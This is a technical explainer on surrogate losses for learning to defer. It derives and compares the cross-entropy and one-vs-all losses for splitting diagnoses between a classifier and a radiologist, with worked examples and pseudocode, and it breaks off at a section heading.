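# Surrogate losses for learning to defer: how cross-entropy and one-vs-all training divide work between a classifier and a human, and where they fail

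## The deferral problem and what a training loss must do

Learning to defer is a machine-learning method for dividing decisions between a model and a human. The model classifies cases and picks out those the human should classify instead. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a hospital that uses a model and a radiologist to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a trained rule determines whether the model's or the radiologist's reading becomes the diagnosis.

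The hospital could instead show the model's reading to the radiologist as a second opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in an experiment with professional radiologists and found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, the best design sends each case either to the human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. Mozannar and colleagues arrive at the same design because they have the opposite concern, that people rely too much on AI output when it is wrong.

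A training record for such a system has three parts: the input $x$, here the film; the true label $y$, which is the correct diagnosis out of $K$ possible labels; and the human's answer $m$, which is the radiologist's reading of that film. The labels $y$ often come from people too, but they should not come from the same person as $m$, because $m$ would then agree with $y$ too often and the records would overstate the human's accuracy. In the X-ray example, $y$ could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and $m$ the reading of one radiologist outside that panel. Collecting both answers for every film is expensive, which Mozannar and colleagues give as a reason for using small model classes, such as linear ones.

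The human is a fixed part of the problem. Training changes the model and leaves the radiologist as they are.

### System error and the best possible rule

The model has a *classifier* $h(x)$, which predicts a label, and a *rejector* $r(x)$, which assigns the case to the classifier if $r(x)=0$ and to the human if $r(x)=1$. The rejector can use only $x$, because it decides before anyone asks the human. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the classifier answers.

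The *system error* is the share of cases in which whoever answered was wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it as

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Only one of the two terms can be non-zero in any case. If the human answers, the classifier's mistake costs nothing, and the reverse. One minus the system error is the system accuracy.

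Suppose for a moment that we knew all the probabilities involved and could use any functions we liked for $h$ and $r$. Then we could choose the best action for each $x$ separately. If the classifier answers with label $k$, it is wrong with probability $1-P(Y=k\mid x)$, so it should name the most probable label. If the human answers, the error probability is $1-P(M=Y\mid x)$, where $M$ is the human's answer before we have seen it. The smaller of these two error probabilities wins, which gives the rule that Mozannar and Sontag prove optimal:

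$$h^*(x)=\arg\max_{k}P(Y=k\mid x),\qquad r^*(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \max_k P(Y=k\mid x)\le P(M=Y\mid x).$$

In words: predict the most probable label, and defer when the human's chance of being right is at least that label's probability.

Here is a small example, with invented numbers. Two kinds of film, A and B, are equally common.

| Who answers | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
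| Classifier alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Human alone | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Ideal deferral | 95% (classifier) | 90% (human) | 92.5% |

The ideal rejector sends every B film to the human. Coverage is then 50% and the system error is 7.5%, half of the human's 15%. A classifier and rejector like these are *complementary*, meaning the system errs less than the classifier or the human would alone. The classifier and the human each take the cases they handle better, so the classifier lowers the system's error even though it is weaker than the human overall.

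How can the human be right more often than the most probable label, if $h^*$ is the best classifier anyone could build? The human must know something that is not in $x$. A human who saw only $x$ would name label $k$ with some probability $P(M=k\mid x)$, and the chance of being right would be

$$P(M=Y\mid x)=\sum_k P(M=k\mid x)\,P(Y=k\mid x).$$

This is a weighted average of the label probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With a perfect classifier, deferral therefore lowers the error only where the human has information the classifier lacks. Radiologists often have such information, which may include the patient's history. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used discharge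 summaries written before each X-ray to estimate the prior probability of each finding, as a stand-in for what clinicians know before they look at the film.

Deferral can also help because real classifiers are imperfect. A model with few parameters or little training data will do worse than $h^*$ on some cases, and a human who sees exactly the same film may do better than the model on them. Most of the difficulties with training losses come from this second situation.

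### From rejection to deferral

Researchers studied letting a machine decline to answer long before they modelled the human who answers instead. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a decision problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. When each rejection has a fixed loss $c$ and each error has loss 1, the rule is to reject if the most probable label has probability at most $1-c$. This is the deferral rule above for a human who is right with probability $1-c$ on every case.

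In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, kept the fixed rejection cost but trained the classifier together with a separate rejection function. Earlier methods mostly rejected a case when the classifier's score was close to its decision boundary. The paper gives a one-dimensional example where that cannot work. The best linear classifier switches labels at a point $\theta$, and the inputs worth rejecting all lie below some other point. A threshold on the classifier's score rejects an interval centred on $\theta$, so no threshold produces the right region, whereas a separate rejection function produces it easily.

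In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for rejecting an example with an actual decision maker's loss, and introduced the name "learning to defer". They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the decision maker has the same loss on every example. They give the example of a melanoma detector that recognises non-pigmented melanomas poorly. A rejection rule would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

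Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, estimated the algorithm's error and the human's error case by case and allocated the work accordingly. Their data were photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic retinopathy. The error rate was roughly 5.5% for doctors, 4% for an algorithm reading every image, and about 3.5% for the best division of the images between them. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and its mistakes were concentrated in a small set. Not all of this gain is due to deferral in the sense used above, because Raghu and colleagues also spent the doctors' freed time on the remaining images, so that several doctors' judgments could count for one image.

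Two simple methods came out of this work, and they serve as the baselines for anything more elaborate.

*Selective prediction* trains a classifier on the labels alone and defers the cases where the classifier's confidence is lowest, regardless of how well the human handles those cases.

*Compare-confidence*, the approach of Raghu and colleagues, trains a classifier on the labels and, separately, a second model to predict whether the human is right. It defers whenever the human's predicted probability of being right is higher than the probability the classifier assigns to its top label.

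If the human in the table were instead right on 99% of A films and 50% of B films, the ideal rejector would defer A and keep B, for an accuracy of 79.5%. Selective prediction misses this because it defers B first, where the classifier is least confident. Deferring only B gives 72.5% and deferring everything gives 74.5%, so its best threshold defers nothing and leaves accuracy at 77.5%.

Compare-confidence would get this case right, given good estimates, but it trains the classifier without taking the human into account. Suppose the human is again the original one, who is right on 90% of B films, and the model class is too small to do well on both kinds at once. One setting of its parameters gives the 95% on A and 60% on B in the table, and another gives 99% on A and 30% on B. The second classifier is much worse by itself, at 64.5%, but the team that uses it on A and the human on B reaches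 94.5% instead of 92.5%. Compare-confidence will not find it, because its first step picks the classifier with the better average over all films. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained this way cannot adapt to the human's strengths and weaknesses. This is the main argument for training the classifier and the rejector jointly.

### Surrogate losses and their guarantees

Joint training would ideally choose $h$ and $r$ to minimise the system error on the training records. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, cannot do this directly because the system error is a count. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to find small parameter changes that lower it. But a small enough change alters no answers on the training films, so the count stays the same and its slope is zero. At the rare points where an answer flips, the count jumps and has no slope.

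The problem remains difficult with other search methods. Mozannar and colleagues proved that it is computationally hard even for linear classifiers and rejectors, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) still describes direct optimisation as often intractable for commonly used model classes.

A *surrogate loss* is a loss that gradient descent can minimise, used in place of the system error. Ordinary classification already uses one, usually cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ when the classifier gives the true label probability $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers this loss from 0.51 to 0.11, even though with two labels the classifier is correct at both values. Unlike the error count, cross-entropy has a slope that gradient descent can follow at every value of $p$.

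The usual design gives the model $K+1$ outputs, a score $g_y(x)$ for each label and a *deferral score* $g_{\text{defer}}(x)$. The classifier picks the label with the highest score, and the rejector defers when the deferral score is at least as high as that label's score. (*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses the same comparison for abstention at a fixed cost.) The surrogate is a function of these scores, the true label $y$, and whether the human was right. Minimizing it has to push the deferral score above every label score on inputs where the human is more likely to be right than the classifier, and below the highest label score on all other inputs. The two most common choices are the cross-entropy loss of Mozannar and Sontag and the one-vs-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick (2022).

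We care about system error, but training minimizes a surrogate loss, so we need some assurance that a low surrogate loss means a low system error. There are two standard kinds of assurance.

A surrogate $L$ is *Bayes-consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system error. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, state this as a limit. For any distribution of cases and any sequence of score functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$,

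$$L(g_n)\to\inf_{g}L(g)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_{0\text{-}1}(g_n)\to\inf_{g}L_{0\text{-}1}(g),$$

where $L(g)$ is the average surrogate loss over that distribution and both infima (the lowest values that can be approached) run over all functions of $x$. For example, if 95% and 60% are the best that any function of the film can do on A and B, then minimising a Bayes-consistent loss over all functions yields the 7.5% system error in the table.

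Bayes-consistency concerns minimization over all functions, but in practice training searches a restricted class, such as linear models or networks of a fixed size. That class may not contain the ideal classifier and rejector. Bayes-consistency does not guarantee that, among the systems in the class, one with a lower surrogate loss also has a lower system error.

It is easy to make the two orders disagree, even without a human. Take ten cases with two labels, and suppose the class contains only two classifiers. The first gives the true label probability 0.9 on nine cases and 0.0001 on the tenth. It makes one error in ten, and its average cross-entropy loss is about 1.02, nearly all of it from the single confident mistake. The second gives the true label 0.6 on five cases and 0.4 on the other five. It makes five errors in ten, and its average loss is about 0.71. Minimising the loss selects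 the classifier with five times as many errors. Mozannar and Sontag cite a general result of this kind for linear classifiers with two labels: if even the best one makes some errors, the one that a convex surrogate selects can have arbitrarily high error. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, without separate valleys for gradient descent to get stuck in.)

The other guarantee covers restricted classes, but only when the data are *realizable*, meaning that some classifier and rejector in the chosen class make no system errors. Suppose the films are points on a plane, the human is right about every film on one side of a straight line, and a second straight line separates healthy from sick films on the other side. A linear classifier and a linear rejector can then divide the work without error, however badly the classifier does on the human's side. The condition is therefore weaker than in the work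 of Cortes and colleagues, where data were realizable only if some classifier was right about every case without rejecting any.

A surrogate is *realizable-consistent* for a class if minimising it within that class gives zero system error whenever the data are realizable. On the films just described, minimising such a loss over linear scores would produce a team that makes no errors, if linear scores can express the two lines.

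Neither guarantee implies the other. Mao and colleagues point out that realizable-consistency concerns only distributions on which zero error is possible, while Bayes-consistency must hold for all distributions. The mixture-of-experts loss, a descendant of the one in Madras and colleagues, is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent. The cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses are both Bayes-consistent, but Mozannar and colleagues showed that neither is realizable-consistent. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag thought it unclear which property would matter more in practice. Realizable-consistency may matter less because zero system error requires a human who is never wrong on the cases they receive, which is unlikely in radiology, for example. But a loss that misses a perfect division of labour when the model class contains one has failed on about the easiest problem possible. Compare-confidence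 is also Bayes-consistent, so Bayes-consistency alone is no reason to prefer cross-entropy or one-vs-all to this simple baseline.

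## Training with the cross-entropy loss

Mozannar and Sontag derived the cross-entropy loss by treating deferral as one more label. The model then makes a single choice among $K+1$ actions, a problem standard classification losses already handle. Earlier Bayes-consistent losses for learning with rejection, including the one by Cortes and colleagues, covered only two labels. Mozannar and Sontag cite a 2019 proof by Ni and colleagues that losses of that design can't be Bayes-consistent with more than two labels.

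### From costs to a loss

Let action $i$, for $i=1,\dots,K$, mean answering with label $i$, and let action $K+1$ mean deferring. Each action $i$ has a cost $c(i)$ that depends on the training record. If only errors matter, answering with label $i$ costs 0 when $i=y$ and 1 otherwise, and deferring costs 0 when $m=y$ and 1 otherwise. The average cost of the chosen actions is then the system error. Researchers call learning with costs that vary from case to case cost-sensitive learning.

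A softmax turns the $K+1$ scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\exp g_i(x)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\exp g_k(x)},$$

where $g_{K+1}$ is the deferral score $g_{\text{defer}}$, and $p_{\text{defer}}$ is another name for $p_{K+1}$. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate for general costs is

$$\tilde L_{CE}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\log p_i(x).$$

The loss weights each action's log-probability by the largest cost minus the action's own cost, which is what the action saves compared with the worst one. Minimising the loss moves probability towards the actions that save the most. Subtracting each cost from the largest one makes every weight zero or positive, which keeps the loss from falling without limit. If the costs themselves were the weights, the sum to minimise would be $\sum_i c(i)\log p_i$, which falls without limit as the probability of any action with a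 positive cost goes to zero.

With plain errors the largest cost is always 1, because at least one label is wrong. The weights are then as follows.

| Action | Cost if human right | Weight | Cost if human wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the true label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer with any other label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At most two terms remain, and they make up the cross-entropy loss for deferral:

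$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

When the human was wrong on a record, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the true label as its target. When the human was right, there are two targets, the true label and deferral, which compete for probability because all the outputs share one softmax. For example, if the model gives the true label a probability of 0.5 and deferral 0.3, the loss is 0.69 if the human was wrong and 1.90 if the human was right. The lowest possible loss on a record the human got right is 1.39, with half the probability on each target, even if both the classifier and the human are certain to be right.

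Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, reached the same loss by rewriting the system error. Let $a$ be the action the model chooses. For one human and plain errors, the system's error on a record equals

$$\mathbb{1}[a\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\mathbb{1}[a\neq \text{defer}]-\mathbb{1}[m=y].$$

To check this, suppose the model defers. Deferral never equals the true label, so the first term is 1. The second term is 0, and the third subtracts 1 if the human is right. The total is 0 if the human is right and 1 if the human is wrong, as it should be. If the model answers by itself, the second and third terms cancel, leaving the first, which counts the classifier's error.

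The last term doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The other two are ordinary error counts, one with $y$ as the target and one with "defer" as the target. Replacing each count with its cross-entropy gives $L_{CE}$. Other classification losses can replace cross-entropy in this derivation, so $L_{CE}$ is one of a family of losses.

Two further properties of $L_{CE}$ help in training. First, it is convex in the scores, and therefore in the parameters of a linear model. This doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their scores aren't linear in their parameters. Second, if the logarithms are to base 2, the loss on a record is at least the system's error on it. When the system is wrong, it has chosen an action other than the true label, and that action had at least as much probability as the true label. The true label's probability was therefore at most one half, so the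 first term of the loss is at least 1.

### What the loss is minimised by

Imagine 100 films that look the same to the model, with three possible diagnoses. The first diagnosis is true for 60 of them, the second for 30 and the third for 10. The human is right on 70. Added up over the 100 films, the loss is

$$-60\log p_1-30\log p_2-10\log p_3-70\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. The weights add up to 170, so the best softmax outputs are 60/170 = 0.353, 30/170 = 0.176, 10/170 = 0.059 and 70/170 = 0.412. The last of these is the deferral output, and it is the largest, so the model defers. This is correct because the human errs on 30% of these films, while the best available label is wrong on 40%. If the human were right on only 50 films, the outputs would be 0.400, 0.200, 0.067 and 0.333,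 and the classifier would answer.

For the general case, write $q(x)=P(M=Y\mid x)$ for the probability that the human is right. The expected loss at $x$ is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(Y=i\mid x)\log p_i(x)-q(x)\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The label probabilities add up to one, so the weights in this sum add up to $1+q(x)$. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the score $g_i$ is $(1+q(x))\,p_i(x)-P(Y=i\mid x)$ for a label, and $(1+q(x))\,p_{\text{defer}}(x)-q(x)$ for deferral. Setting these slopes to zero gives the minimiser:

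$$p_i(x)=\frac{P(Y=i\mid x)}{1+q(x)},\qquad p_{\text{defer}}(x)=\frac{q(x)}{1+q(x)}.$$

The outputs all have the same denominator, so they are in the same order as the probabilities in their numerators. The most probable label therefore gets the highest label score, and the deferral score is at least as high exactly when the human's probability of being right is at least that label's probability. This is the optimal rule from the previous section. If training can use any function of $x$, it can set the scores at each $x$ separately and reach this minimum everywhere, so $L_{CE}$ is Bayes-consistent. The same argument covers general costs, where the minimising outputs are proportional to the expected savings and the action with the lowest expected cost gets the highest score.

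The outputs add up to one, but they aren't the probabilities of being right. In the example, the first label is right 60% of the time, but its output is 0.353. When the loss is at its minimum, $p_{\text{defer}}$ is at most one half, even if the human is always right.

A trained model only gets close to the minimum. In their 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues bounded how much this can matter. With one human, and a model class whose best surrogate loss is as low as that of all functions together, their bound is

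$$\text{excess system error}\;\le\;2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}},$$

where "excess" means the distance from the lowest value the class can reach. A surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum thus guarantees a system error within about 2.8 percentage points of the best. At a distance of 0.01 the guarantee is only 28 points. The bound is more informative than plain Bayes-consistency because it applies before training has converged, but it's too loose to predict the error of a real system. It also depends on a rich model class. For smaller classes, the general version adds terms for how far the class falls short.

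### The training procedure

An existing classifier needs only one more output unit and the new loss. Mozannar and Sontag also computed the deferral score with a separate network and got identical results in their experiment. One trained model is therefore enough, whereas compare-confidence needs two.

```
# training, for one record (x, y, m)
scores = model(x)              # K label scores, then the deferral score
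logp   = log_softmax(scores)   # one softmax over all K+1 outputs
right  = 1 if m == y else 0
loss   = -logp[y] - right * logp[K+1]

# use, for a new case x
scores = model(x)
label  = argmax(scores[1..K])
if scores[K+1] >= scores[label]:  ask the human
else:                             answer with label
```

The softmax must run over all $K+1$ outputs. If the label term used a softmax over the $K$ labels alone, the deferral score would no longer affect the label probabilities, and the derivation above would not apply. The human's answer affects the loss only through whether it was right, so every wrong answer has the same effect.

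In their 2023 comparison of deferral methods, Mozannar and colleagues measured system accuracy on a validation set after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and kept the version of the model that scored highest. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test.

Classifier accuracy is the wrong measure here because it counts mistakes on films that go to the radiologist and ignores bad deferral decisions. The validation value of $L_{CE}$ is also unreliable, since a lower surrogate loss can come with a higher system error.

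The deferral rule can also have an adjustable threshold $\tau$, so that the model defers when $g_{\text{defer}}(x)-\max_y g_y(x)\ge\tau$. The theory gives $\tau=0$, but another value may do better on validation data if training has left the deferral score generally too high or too low. The threshold can also limit how many cases go to the human. If a radiologist can read only 30 of every 100 films, the hospital can sort past films by the score difference, set $\tau$ so that 30% of them lie above it, and use that threshold for new films. Mozannar and Sontag ranked chest X-rays this way to compare methods at every level of coverage.

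Those X-ray experiments used a version of the deferral loss only in the last of four training epochs. The network, pre-trained on ordinary photographs, was first trained for three epochs with ordinary cross-entropy on the labels. Using $L_{CE}$ for those three epochs as well gave similar results. A hospital that already has a good classifier may therefore not have to train a new one from scratch, at least where the classifier needs little adapting to the human.

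### Weighting the label term

Where the human is right, $L_{CE}$ still rewards fitting the true label, although the system could simply defer. A small model may have better uses for its limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag therefore proposed a version with a weight $\alpha\ge 0$ on the label term of these records:

$$L_{CE}^{\alpha}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

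Setting $\alpha=1$ gives $L_{CE}$. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 gives more weight to the records the human got wrong when training the classifier, so it concentrates on cases where the human needs help. With $\alpha=0$, the only target on a record the human got right is deferral. Mozannar and Sontag needed $\alpha=0$ in one experiment with linear models. Values above 1 make deferral less likely.

Any $\alpha$ other than 1 loses Bayes-consistency. Suppose the human is right with probability $q$ whatever the true label is. In the minimiser, the weight on label $i$ is then $P(Y=i\mid x)\,(1-q+\alpha q)$, while the weight on deferral is still $q$. On films where the best label is right 80% of the time and the human 70%, $\alpha=1$ gives weights of 0.80 and 0.70, so the classifier correctly answers. With $\alpha=0.5$, the label's weight falls to $0.8\times0.65=0.52$, so the model defers and the error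 on these films rises from 20% to 30%. In the earlier example, where deferral was correct, $\alpha=2$ raises the first label's weight to $0.6\times1.7=1.02$ against 0.7 for deferral, so the classifier wrongly keeps the case.

The weight can change which label the classifier picks. Suppose label 1 has probability 0.55 and label 2 has 0.45, and the human recognises half of the label 1 cases and none of the label 2 cases. With $\alpha=0$, the weights are 0.275 for label 1, 0.45 for label 2 and 0.275 for deferral, so the classifier picks label 2 even though label 1 is more probable. Adjusting $\tau$ can undo some wrong deferrals, but it can't correct the ranking of the labels.

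So $\alpha$ is a gamble that the benefit of focusing a limited model outweighs the distortion. Nothing in the theory says which value is best, and the usual answer is to try several. Training a new model for each value is expensive, so Mozannar and Sontag suggest a shorter search:

1. Split the training records, for example 80 to 20. Train on the larger part with $\alpha=1$, or with ordinary cross-entropy on the labels.
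2. For each candidate $\alpha$ on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 10, continue training that model on the smaller part.
3. For each resulting model, pick the threshold $\tau$ with the highest system accuracy on the validation set, and keep the best pair of $\alpha$ and $\tau$.

They found that this often works as well as full retraining, especially when most of the gain comes from deferring the right cases and little from adapting the classifier to the human. This condition matters because the first step trains the classifier to fit every case, and a short second step may not change it much. If the model is small and the human's strengths are uneven, adapting the classifier is the main reason to use $\alpha$, so full retraining seems safer.

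### When few cases have human answers

$L_{CE}$ requires a human answer for every training case, but datasets often have labels for every case and answers from the particular human for only a few. For example, a radiologist new to a hospital has read none of its old films. Training only on the cases that the human answered would waste most of the labels.

To fill in the missing answers, Mozannar and Sontag train a model on the answered records to predict from $x$ whether the human errs. They use it to mark the human "right" or "wrong" on all the other records, then train with $L_{CE}$ on the full set. This is easier than predicting the human's actual answers, because the loss depends only on whether the human is right, however many labels there are. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from crowd workers, this method gave slightly higher system accuracy than training on the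 unanswered records first and then fine-tuning on the answered ones to learn deferral.

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, developed this idea for cases where the human has answered only a handful of images. First, they train a network on all the true labels and keep its internal representation of each image, a short list of numbers that captures what matters for the task. Second, they train a model on these representations to predict whether the human is right. This model also learns from unanswered images, by using its confident predictions for lightly altered copies as training targets for heavily altered copies of the same images. Third, they generate an artificial answer for each unanswered image, which is the true label if the model predicts that the human would be right and a random wrong label otherwise.

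In tests of the method on chest X-rays with answers from real radiologists, six answers per class were enough for every deferral algorithm tried to beat both the radiologist alone and the AI model alone. On average, the systems reached 98.96% of the accuracy they had with a complete set of answers.

The first step seems to matter a great deal when there are few human answers to learn from. For one simulated human who had answered 40 images, the score for how well the artificial answers matched the human's record was 79.7 with the learned representation and 68.8 without it. With 1,000 answers or more, a plain support vector machine (a standard classifier from before deep learning) on the same representation did as well as the more complicated second step or slightly better. The second step is therefore useful mainly when there are few answers.

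Both methods fill in a definite "right" or "wrong", which can go badly if the human's errors are hard to predict. Suppose the human is right on 70% of films of every kind. The best guess for each single film is then "right", so the filled-in records show a human who never errs. If nearly all the records are filled in, $q(x)$ is close to 1 in training and the model defers almost everything, including films on which the classifier is right 95% of the time. A simple remedy is to put the predicted probability $\hat q(x)$ into the loss instead of a yes or no:

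$$-\log p_y(x)-\hat q(x)\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

If $\hat q(x)$ is accurate, this has the same minimiser as $L_{CE}$ with real answers.

Another way to save effort is to choose which answers to collect. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) presents active learning schemes, in which the algorithm selects cases for the human to label, with the aim of needing as few human answers as possible. This requires a human who is available during training, whereas filling in missing answers works with whatever answers already exist.

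More recent work has extended both approaches to several humans. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* describes algorithms that query only some of the experts on each training case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that generates artificial answers from a few demonstrations by each expert.

The validation and test sets still need real human answers. System accuracy measured on filled-in answers would partly reflect the model that filled them in. If that model overestimates the human's accuracy, the measured system accuracy will be too high and will favour systems that defer too much.

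## Training with the one-vs-all loss and checking its probabilities

The probability that the human is right on a case has uses besides deciding who answers. For example, a hospital could ask for a second reading of any deferred film on which the radiologist has only a 60% chance of being right. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed that models trained with the cross-entropy loss estimate this probability badly. They proposed the one-vs-all loss as a remedy.

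### The fault in the softmax estimate

At the minimum of $L_{CE}$, the deferral output is $p_{\text{defer}}=q/(1+q)$, where $q(x)$ is the human's probability of being right. Solving for $q$ gives an estimate of the human's accuracy:

$$\hat q_{CE}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{defer}}(x)}{1-p_{\text{defer}}(x)}.$$

For the 100 films on which the human was right 70 times, $p_{\text{defer}}$ was 0.412, and 0.412/0.588 is 0.70, which matches the human's accuracy. But a trained network only comes near the minimum of the loss, and its softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1. Whenever $p_{\text{defer}}$ exceeds one half, the estimate exceeds 1, which no probability can do. An output of 0.6 gives an estimate of 1.5. Below one half, the formula magnifies small errors. If training left $p_{\text{defer}}$ at 0.462 instead of 0.412, the estimate would be 0.86 instead of 0.70, so an error of 0.05 in the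 output would become an error of about 0.16 in the estimate.

This doesn't contradict the Bayes-consistency of $L_{CE}$, because the deferral decision depends only on the order of the scores, which can be right even when the estimate of the human's accuracy is meaningless. If the human is always right and two labels are equally likely, the loss is lowest when the network outputs 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferral. A network that puts nearly all its probability on deferral makes the same correct decision, but its estimate of the human's accuracy is far above 1. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often ends in solutions like this.

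They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. Of the 10,000 test images, 39.4% had an estimate above 1.

An estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often the human is right: among all cases with an estimate of 0.7, the human should be right on 70%. The *expected calibration error* measures the average departure from this. To compute it, sort the test cases into bins by their estimates and take

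$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|a_b-\bar q_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ cases are in bin $b$, $a_b$ is the share of them on which the human was right, and $\bar q_b$ is their average estimate. Suppose 60 of 100 films have estimates around 0.9 and the human is right on 80% of them, while the other 40 have estimates around 0.5 and the human is right on 55%. The error is then $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$, or 8%.

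After Verma and Nalisnick clipped all estimates above 1 to 1, the calibration error in the CIFAR-10 test was 7.58%, compared with 3.01% for a model trained with the one-vs-all loss. Clipping makes the estimates valid probabilities but leaves them too high. A clipped estimate implies that the human can't be wrong, although this simulated human was wrong on at least a quarter of the images in every class.

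### One yes/no question per score

The one-vs-all loss keeps the $K+1$ scores and the decision rule of the cross-entropy method. It changes how training combines the scores. Each label score now belongs to a separate yes/no question, "is this the true label?", and the deferral score belongs to the question "is the human right?". The logistic loss for a question with score $z$ is $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ if the answer is yes and $\phi(-z)$ if it is no. Adding up the questions gives

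$$L_{OvA}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\phi(g_{\text{defer}})+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\phi(-g_{\text{defer}}),$$

where $k$ runs over the $K$ labels and every score is a function of $x$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each score into a probability of "yes", and the estimate of the human's accuracy is simply

$$\hat q_{OvA}(x)=\sigma(g_{\text{defer}}(x)),$$

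which always lies between 0 and 1. In code, only the loss differs from the cross-entropy procedure:

```
# training, for one record (x, y, m)
scores    = model(x)                    # K label scores, then the deferral score
target    = zeros(K+1)
target[y] = 1
target[K+1] = 1 if m == y else 0
loss = sum(binary_cross_entropy(sigmoid(scores), target))

# estimated probability that the human is right on a new case
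q_hat = sigmoid(model(x)[K+1])
```

In the earlier example of 100 films, the three diagnoses are true for 60, 30 and 10 films, and the human is right on 70. The question of whether the first diagnosis is true has 60 yes and 40 no answers, so its loss is lowest at a probability of 0.6, which is a score of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. In the same way, the best probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two diagnoses and 0.7 for the human being right.

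| Question | Yes answers | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it diagnosis 1? | 60 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Is it diagnosis 2? | 30 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| Is it diagnosis 3? | 10 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| Is the human right? | 70 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The deferral score is the highest, so the model defers, as it did under $L_{CE}$. If the human were right on only 50 films, the deferral score would be 0 and the classifier would answer. The probabilities in the table add up to 1.7. They can exceed 1 because the human and the classifier can both be right about the same film.

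The consistency proof generalises this example. The expected loss at $x$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\eta_k\,\phi(g_k)+(1-\eta_k)\,\phi(-g_k)\big]+q\,\phi(g_{\text{defer}})+(1-q)\,\phi(-g_{\text{defer}}),$$

with $\eta_k=P(Y=k\mid x)$. Each score appears in only one bracket or pair of terms, so training over all functions can minimise each part by itself. The slope of the first part with respect to $g_k$ is $\sigma(g_k)-\eta_k$, which is zero when $\sigma(g_k)=\eta_k$. In the same way, $\sigma(g_{\text{defer}})=q$ at the minimum. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the scores are in the same order as the probabilities, which again gives the optimal rule.

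The highest score still gives the best action when all the scores are negative, as happens when three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and the human is right 30% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick prove the result for any strictly proper composite loss, which is a yes/no loss whose expected value is smallest only at the score that an increasing function, such as the sigmoid, converts to the true probability.

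### What the separation implies for the classifier

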